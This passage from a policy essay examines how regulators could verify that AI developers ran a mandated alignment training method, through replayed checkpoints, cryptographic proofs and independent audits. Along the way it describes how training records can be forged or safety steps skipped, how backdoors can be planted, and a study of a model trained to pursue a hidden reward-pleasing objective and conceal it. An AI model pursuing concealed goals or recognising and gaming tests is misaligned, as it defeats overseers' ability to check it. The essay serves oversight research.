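3. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment. Developers of large models already do this.
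4. After training, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
5. The verifier recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the data order follow from it. It also confirms that the last checkpoint matches the finished model.
6. For each segment between two checkpoints, the verifier runs quick tests on a small sample of the data to see whether the model had just learned from it.
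7. The verifier re-runs any segments that look suspicious, and may add some at random. If it starts from one checkpoint and uses the recorded data, it should arrive very close to the next checkpoint.

The seed stops a developer from training a model on forbidden data and then constructing innocent-looking data that would produce the same weights. Because of the seed, changing a single item reshuffles the whole order of the data, so a forger can't know what the weights will be when training reaches any given item.

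The quick tests rely on the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer skipped a passage it claims to have used, the improvement is missing. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any re-runs.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The tests distinguished honest segments from ones in which the researchers had skipped some of the data, even when the skipped share was small. The underlying effect was clearer in a model with a billion weights. An alignment mandate most needs to catch skipped data, because a developer saves time and money by leaving out safety training.

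Secretly added data is harder to detect, since a verifier can't test for passages it doesn't know about. A large addition moves the weights further than expected within a segment, but a small one does not. A small addition can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off.

A more serious gap for alignment is that the method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates training data during training and nobody can specify that data in advance. The method might work for Li and colleagues' training on synthetic documents, but not for the last stage of deliberative alignment, which uses reinforcement learning.

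### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false and a verifier re-runs n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks give a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If it did so only half the time, the verifier would need about 600 checks for the same chance.

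A 95% chance of detection would be a strong deterrent. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a regulator that caught half of all violations needed a fine above 34. Catching 95% would lower that threshold to about 18.

Random checks of the whole training run work much less well if the developer cheats only in the alignment stage. If alignment makes up 1% of the run and the developer fakes 1% of that stage, only one segment in 10,000 is false. A verifier that samples the whole run needs about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false segment. If it samples only the alignment stage, it needs about 300.

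A law should therefore require developers to record where alignment training begins and ends, and to save checkpoints much more often during it. Choi and colleagues saved one about every 490 million tokens, and Li and colleagues' whole set of alignment documents is less than a tenth of that length.

The inspector may be able to repeat the whole alignment training stage instead of checking samples of it. If the stage takes 1% of the computation in a $100 million run, repeating it costs about $1 million.

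A developer could also leave the alignment stage intact and undo its effect afterwards. If ten steps in a run of 85,000 were false, 300 random checks would miss all ten more than 96% of the time. The inspector would therefore have to check everything between the start of alignment training and the model's release far more closely than the rest of the run.

### Getting the same numbers twice

Choi and colleagues' method accepts a re-run that ends close to the recorded checkpoint, because two honest runs rarely match exactly. A forger can exploit that tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several successful attacks on an earlier scheme that compared weights in this way.

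The mismatch comes from rounding. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different types of GPU, the chips that do most AI training, add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same training gives increasingly different results on two types of GPU.

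Srivastava and colleagues had the developer calculate with more digits than the model needed and round regularly. When a number was close to the boundary between rounding up and down, the developer recorded its choice and the auditor copied it. This produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

Exact matching also makes disputes easy to settle. The developer and the auditor compare hashes of the weights at the midpoint of the run. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half; if not, it is in the first. They keep halving the search range until they find the first step where their results differ, which takes about 17 comparisons in a run of 85,000 steps. A judge then has to repeat only a short stretch of training. But the auditor must first have repeated the whole run, so the scheme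 suits a serious dispute better than a routine inspection.

Exact replay has since worked on a model more than ten times as large. In September 2026 Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* how they fixed the order of every addition and every item of data, so that anyone can replay any step of the pre-training on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple chip and get the same result to the last bit. One machine could not feasibly replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

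Making exact replay possible meant that Open-1B trained about five times more slowly than it would have with standard optimized software. Slowing a whole frontier run that much would be an enormous safety tax. However, a regulator that only wants to know whether the developer ran M could require exact replay for the alignment stage alone. If that stage is 1% of the run, making it five times slower lengthens the whole run by about 4%.

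*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports a much smaller slowdown, at most 19% on a model with 2 billion weights. Its software runs alongside training and signs a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, and a verifier replays a few randomly chosen updates. The fast version assumes that the developer can't forge or alter the program that signs the record, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma designed the system mainly to make machine-learning research more trustworthy, and the assumption may be reasonable there, but a company facing a large fine would have more money and more reason to attack the program.

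Frontier models are still far larger than any of these. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, about 200 times as many as Liu and Sharma's largest model. According to *OVIG* (2026), a paper on a related method, exact replay is difficult to use in the highly optimized systems companies train on. *SciCheck* (2026) combines two weaker checks. It replays short stretches of the training run, which should match the original apart from small rounding differences, and tests whether the whole run looks like something the declared procedure would have produced.

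An inspector might also be able to replay reinforcement learning. The developer could record every answer the model gave, with its score, and publish a hash of each batch during training. The hashes would make it hard to invent a different record afterwards, and the inspector could repeat the updates from the recorded answers. Gensyn's demonstration covered only pre-training, so it doesn't show how much this would slow reinforcement learning.

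### Proof without disclosure

Replaying a training run usually means giving the verifier access to the developer's data, code and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by using cryptography to convince the verifier that a certain training procedure produced certain weights, without revealing anything else.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design that they think would add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Until recently, zero-knowledge verification looked impractical for large models, and they cite an estimate that it would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

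In one design, the developer publishes hashes of its data, its starting weights and the structure of its model before training begins. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results. A device the auditor has attached to the network also hashes the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The auditor then challenges the developer on randomly chosen steps. For each one, the developer repeats the calculation privately and proves, without revealing the numbers involved, that they match the published hashes and follow from one another.

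Most of the estimated cost comes from making the chips' arithmetic repeatable, and the estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable prototype to take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They have not yet measured the full system's performance, and they list 13 problems that researchers would still have to solve.

Their first version would cover only pre-training. Later versions would add reinforcement learning and models split into many specialized parts, a design that several of the largest open models use. They start with pre-training because it is the simplest case and uses the most computation. An alignment mandate would need the opposite order, because developers apply most alignment techniques after pre-training.

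Proofs for a short alignment stage might become available sooner. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe an existing system, VeriLoRA, that takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about three days. But VeriLoRA proves a simplified version of the arithmetic, so a developer could not use it to prove exactly what its GPUs had done.

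Security chips are another way to check how a model was trained. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype in which a chip on the server measures the software and ties the training data and procedure to the resulting weights. The prototype worked only for fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it. Srivastava and colleagues warn that training inside a protected area of a GPU loses every guarantee if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one such GPU.

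### Is the model in use the one that inspectors checked?

To link the deployed model to the verified training run, the inspector hashes the run's final checkpoint, and the developer must serve a model whose weights have the same hash. Any further training changes the hash, so the developer would have to extend its training record before it released an update. But people outside the company still can't see which weights its servers have loaded.

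Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can publicly commit to one model and then attach to a response a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, adds an overhead of 70 to 95 times the computation needed to produce the response. No company could afford that for every response, but if an inspector demanded proofs for a random one response in a thousand, the computing bill would rise by only 7% to 10%.

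Developers also benefit from such proofs, which protect them against insiders who might tamper with a model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, reports that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. This makes the model's identity the easiest of the three claims to verify, at least for models the developer has declared. None of these methods would reveal a secret second model in an undeclared data center.

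### Did the training work?

Even a faultless training record would not prove that the model is aligned. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

Ordinary tests are a weak check, because models can recognize them. Auditors with more access may do better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The model tried to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. For instance, it had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers had also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

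Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers and examined the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it.

One model and four teams are too few to establish a success rate. The training data also openly discussed the reward models' supposed preferences, which made the search easier. Still, the result is a good reason for a law to give auditors the weights and the training data, rather than only the access a customer has.

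*AuditBench* (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent investigating 56 models that each concealed one of 14 behaviors. The agent did best with tools that only question the model from outside. Tools for reading a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but less. Behaviors were easier to find when the researchers had planted them using documents rather than demonstrations. The usefulness of access to the weights therefore depends on the tools for reading them, and access to the training data may have helped the human teams more.

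In both experiments, the researchers knew what was there to find. In a real inspection nobody would know, so a team that found nothing couldn't be sure whether the model was clean or the search was poor. A regulator could measure its inspectors' skill by occasionally giving them models with planted flaws, much as airport authorities send dummy weapons through security. If 10% of models are misaligned, and inspectors catch three-quarters of those and never raise a false alarm, a model that passes has about a 2.7% chance of being misaligned. The true figure would be higher if natural flaws are subtler than planted ones.

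### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR carried out something close to a resident inspection, with staff working at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held some 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work.

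METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. METR was assessing speed rather than alignment, but the terms of access would matter just as much in an inspection of training.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive internal data, which let METR compare what the company had told the public with what it knew privately. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

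However, outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

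Anthropic also dropped one of the planned checks partway through. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but had not reached a conclusion when the check ended. There is no evidence that Anthropic had something to hide. But this is a worse precedent for a legal mandate than the redactions, because it would let a developer cancel a check it was about to fail.

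### Secrets and security

Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, because details of how a leading company trains its models could help less careful rivals catch up. Inspections that replay training also create new opportunities for theft. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures, one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights is about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

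Keeping information from the public does less harm than keeping it from the inspector. Bank examiners read loan files that depositors never see, and depositors rely on the examiners' judgment. METR's readers similarly rely on METR, which saw evidence they could not see. If the developer could also hide the evidence from the inspector, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had complied.

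Choi and colleagues suggest a way to limit the exposure. The developer gives the verifier hashes of its data and weights, and supplies the full files only on a secure computing cluster while the verifier re-runs the chosen segments. The verifier can then check the files against the hashes without taking a copy away.

In the hypothetical case, the steps of M are public, so a developer can't claim that the required procedure is a trade secret. It could keep most of its pre-training private, and the record would contain only a hash of the weights from the start of alignment training. The period between alignment training and release is more difficult, because an inspector must examine all of it and it may include reinforcement learning methods that the developer guards closely.

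A mandate could also correct the weaknesses in METR's arrangement by letting the regulator decide what to redact from a public report and barring developers from ending a check once it has begun. Illinois will require developers to give their auditors unredacted documents, but to replay even one training step, an auditor would also need the checkpoints, the data, the training code and a secure place to run the code.

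## Would a required practice shrink into a checklist?

Even with full access to the training records, an inspector might learn only that the developer had carried out every step the law describes. Steps that work for people who believe in them may work less well once everyone has to take them. The best-studied example comes from surgery, where a government pushed every hospital to adopt a technique soon after it succeeded in a trial.

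### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team stops before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Each time, its members confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, any allergies and the number of sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths fell by almost half after hospitals in eight countries introduced it.

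Ontario told its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared deaths and complications over three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, and found no significant change in either.

| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
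|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Support for staff | A local leader, training and a visit from the researchers | Some education at most hospitals, but no required team training |

Even among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%. The difference therefore isn't explained by the 60% or so who had day surgery, which lowered the average risk. The study was also large enough to rule out a halving of the odds of death. Its results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase.

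Perhaps Ontario's teams often didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals there reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but they did the counting themselves. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial summarized in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was fully completed. Urbach and colleagues suspect that much of this difference reflects which patients got the full checklist, since a team may skip items in a desperate emergency.

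The checklist may also never have worked as well as the first study suggested. Haynes and colleagues had no control group, and the staff knew that researchers were watching. Hospitals are less likely to publish disappointing results.

Later studies are more favorable to the checklist. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, randomized the order in which surgical units at two Norwegian hospitals adopted it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the overall drop in deaths was not significant. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* contrasts Ontario's rapid rollout with a sustained program in South Carolina, where mortality fell by 22%. That program was voluntary, so the hospitals that completed it may have been unusually committed. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical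 Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, deaths after surgery in Scotland fell by 36.6%, with no similar improvement among other patients. Scotland had introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety program, which may explain some of the reduction.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results for the surgical safety checklist. The checklist probably helps where hospitals make an effort to use it properly, though less than the first study suggested. No one could tell from Ontario's published compliance figures which hospitals made that effort and which just had a nurse tick the boxes.

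### How a practice turns into paperwork

Ontario measured whether a team had completed the checklist but not whether anyone had listened, so the easiest way for a busy hospital to improve its published score was to fill in the form. Alignment training allows a similar shortcut. Kutasov and colleagues' best training data lost most of its effect when they left out the step in which the model rewrites its answers. A developer could skip that step and still show an inspector a dataset of the required kind and size.

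Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why records can displace the work they describe. Auditors can't watch everything an organization does, so they examine its internal controls and paperwork. The organization then learns to produce good paperwork, which may have little to do with its real work.

Before the Grenfell Tower fire, a certificate made it easier for the people choosing the building's cladding not to check its safety themselves. The fire spread through the cladding of the London apartment block in June 2017 and killed 72 people. The cladding panels had a plastic core that burned fiercely. Tests more than a decade earlier had shown the manufacturer, Arconic, that the panels performed much worse when folded into the shape later used on the tower. A private certification body issued a favorable certificate in 2008 without seeing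 those results. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger, which the company denies. It also found that everyone involved in choosing the materials thought somebody else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe.

Companies can also shape what counts as compliance. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but did not clearly specify what employers had to do. Many created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which displayed a commitment to the law whether or not they changed who got hired. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. She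 called this symbolic compliance, although she recognized that some of the structures did real good.

California's AI law already leaves room for checklist compliance. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices briefly and in general terms. A rule that named method M would leave less room, but phrases such as "suitable data" would still need interpreting, and the first developers to comply would strongly influence what those phrases came to mean.

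Finally, the checker may depend on the company it checks. The Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work because it lacks the staff to do it all. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to such a failure within four seconds, although in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

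According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), at least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of this test, and none reported it to the agency. Boeing paid the employees in this role, but they were supposed to exercise their judgment on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 survey of them, 39% of those who responded perceived undue pressure.

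### Auditors whom developers choose

AI developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, though the auditors will work for separate companies. The White House accord, which gives its six signatories until the end of December to hire auditors, also lets them choose. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Bullock expects a "race to the bottom", in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He thinks the Illinois provisions are well designed but doubts that a state government has the capacity to run such a program.

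A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for evaluating AI models, license auditors. CAISI could revoke licenses and set rules on conflicts of interest. But Bullock notes that the draft doesn't make clear what happens when an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. The developer might satisfy the law by hiring an auditor, handing over its records and ignoring the advice.

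An unpaid auditor can still depend on the developer. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but needs its permission to see anything. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. Anthropic could also have vetoed a separate review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

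SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that many METR employees would fail the independence rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's conduct since then counts against the suspicion that it would approve whatever it was shown. But a less cooperative developer could refuse access to an evaluator that criticized it, so Gyges's point about authority still stands.

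### What the August risk report left out

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an outsider can catch with enough access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low. Anthropic still thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

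METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" was consistent with that indicator, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published an estimate would have found nothing wrong.

METR also considered the catastrophic risk low, and the disagreement was about wording and emphasis. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive.

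The same risk report disclosed a larger gap between a written safeguard and practice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biological-weapons classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026. A reviewer who read only the policy would have had no reason to suspect an exception.

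Outsiders know about this because Anthropic told them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. A mandate that punished every admitted mistake in full could discourage such candor. American aviation regulators have addressed this problem since the 1970s by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots promptly self-report.

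Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse." Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A proven technique would ease this problem by giving auditors a definite claim to check, namely that the developer ran method M on a particular model. Auditors would still need judgment to decide whether the developer had done it well.

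### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was.

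The three gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

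The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reason to punish a leak, even one with a worthy purpose. But inspectors depend on employees to explain what the records mean, and employees who fear for their jobs will explain less. A law could reduce the conflict by specifying what information employees may give an inspector and through what channel, so they don't have to guess whether answering a question breaks company policy.

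### Remedies that other industries have tried

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories. For one group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

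Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. The new auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show whether the common fund would have worked without the repeat measurements.

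An AI regulator could collect a fee from each frontier developer and choose the auditors itself. The fee would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A shortage of auditors may be a bigger obstacle, because few organizations outside the developers have the necessary skills, and assigning auditors at random does little if only two or three can do the work.

Random inspections have a mixed record. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4% at California workplaces chosen at random for inspection, compared with similar workplaces that were not chosen. But in a separate experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues doubled the number of inspections at some factories, assigning the extra inspections at random, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had already been targeting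 the worst polluters, and the random visits found fewer extreme violations. Targeted and random checks would both be useful in AI. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect all of them, follow up its suspicions, and choose at random which models and which parts of the training to check.

Employees sometimes notice what auditors miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them and auditors 10%. Most of the employees whose names became known lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. This suggests that rewards may work better than protection alone.

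Bullock points out that the draft federal bill would protect employees who report a violation of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover both. Under an alignment mandate, skipping method M would be a violation, so even the draft bill would protect an employee who reported it. It would not protect one who reported that the model still deceived people after the company had used M properly.

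Checks on results would help with that case, but companies can manipulate results too. New York began collecting and publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery around 1990. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) found that the death rate, adjusted for how sick the patients were, fell by 41% in three years. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had a similar program, with other states and concluded that the published scores had led surgeons and hospitals to avoid sicker patients, whose health suffered as a result.

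An AI developer could lower its published deception rate in the same way, by steering its agents during the measurement period away from jobs where they are more likely to lie. The regulator would therefore have to choose the sample of real work without warning the developer, and compare each developer's results on jobs of similar difficulty.

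## Can the rules keep up when techniques change?

Even a developer that carefully follows the required technique will gain little from it if researchers have since found a much better one, or found that the required one fails on newer models. Legislators may hold the industry to an inferior technique by naming one early, or act too late by waiting. How serious each risk is depends on how quickly they can change the rule.

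AI companies release models much faster than legislatures bring laws into force. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Most of the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would not take effect for 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). At four models every seven weeks, Google alone would release about 45 in that time.

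An alignment mandate would have to change only when alignment techniques do, but they can also change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5, its first model trained with the newer methods, two months later. If a better technique appears every T months and a regulator needs L months to adopt each one, the law will be about L/T techniques behind. If a better technique appears every year, for example, the law will be one or two techniques behind with an 18-month delay and about seven behind with a seven-year delay.

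### Designs that the rules kept out

Adaptive headlights work as high beams, but when their sensors detect an oncoming car they dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle its driver. European countries have allowed them since 2006, according to SEMA's *NHTSA Issues Final Rule Allowing Adaptive Driving Beam Headlights* (2022), but the United States did not allow them until 2022. The federal standard set brightness limits for a lower beam and an upper beam, and a beam that combined the two could not meet them, even though the standard never banned adaptive headlights by name.

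TFLcar's *U.S. Car Buyers Will Finally Have Access To Adaptive Headlight Technology* (2022) reports that Toyota had petitioned since 2013 for a change to allow adaptive headlights. In November 2021 Congress gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) two years to allow them, and the agency issued its rule about three months later. Carmakers still could not rely on European approval. IGARR's *USA update of the federal motor vehicle safety standards for lamps* (2022) explains that NHTSA considered Europe's road test not objective enough, and that the agency's rule also differed from the American industry's recommended practice. Some petitioners asked the agency to reconsider, and it did not turn them down until December 2024.

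The headlamp standard was largely performance-based, but it blocked a better design because the people who wrote the test assumed that every car would have two beams. An alignment test could contain a similar assumption. For example, a test that counted deceptive plans in a model's written reasoning would be of little use on a model that reasoned without writing anything down.

Nuclear licensing was slower to change. Nearly all American power reactors use ordinary water for cooling, and the licensing rules were developed around those reactors. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says the rules are a poor fit for many newer designs, some of which use molten salt or gas instead. The old rules did not completely exclude such designs. In December 2023, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed Kairos Power to build a test reactor cooled by molten salt.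 But a developer of an unusual reactor had to work out with the regulator which requirements should apply and seek exemptions from the rest.

In 2019 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) until the end of 2027 to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. The commission finished in March 2026, more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The new rules, called Part 53, took effect on 29 April and are optional, so a company can still apply under the old ones. They may soon change, because the commission issued them during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations ordered by the president (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

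Much of the damage in both cases came from rules that excluded other designs. A law that required method M as a minimum and let developers add to it would do less harm. For example, if the law had required training on imitation test scenarios, Anthropic could still have added the better data it developed later. But a minimum becomes an obstacle when a better method has to replace the old one, such as when the two kinds of training interfere with each other.

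### Cryptography, where software needs a certificate

The US government's encryption rules are probably the closest parallel to a rule requiring a particular AI training technique. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use approved algorithms inside a validated module, the software or hardware that does the encrypting. *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53* (2024) quotes the position of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that unvalidated encryption provides "no protection".

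To get a certificate, a company has an accredited independent laboratory test its cryptographic module against the FIPS 140-3 standard. The laboratory sends its report to a joint American and Canadian program, which reviews it and issues the certificate. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) reports more than 1,000 active modules and more than 5,000 since the program began. A government can therefore enforce detailed technical requirements on a lot of software, but the process has not been quick.

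FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reported that in July 2026, 285 modules were under review, 234 were in laboratory testing and 614 had certificates. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries on 30 November. One storage drive on the list had been awaiting review since August 2025, but a review can't start until the laboratory pays a fee, so NIST may not be responsible for the whole wait.

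The queue has mattered most for post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. OpenSSL, an encryption library that many other programs use, added them in April 2025 but did not receive its certificate until November 2026. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that only 23 of 854 validation records covered either of the two main post-quantum methods. Web browsers were already using such encryption by then. The organizations the government most wanted to protect therefore had fewer ways to adopt the new technique than ordinary people did. In early December 2026 the National Security Agency urged an immediate upgrade, and Hurst warns that an organization may face a deadline to switch with no validated product that would let it comply.

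A validated module may also lose its validation when a company patches a flaw in it, so customers may have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a patched version that isn't validated. FedRAMP now generally prefers the patched version. Its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) lets companies use updates to a validated module, but not any new algorithms that the updates add. An alignment law could similarly let a developer fix a bug in its version of M at once, but require approval before the developer replaced M with something else.

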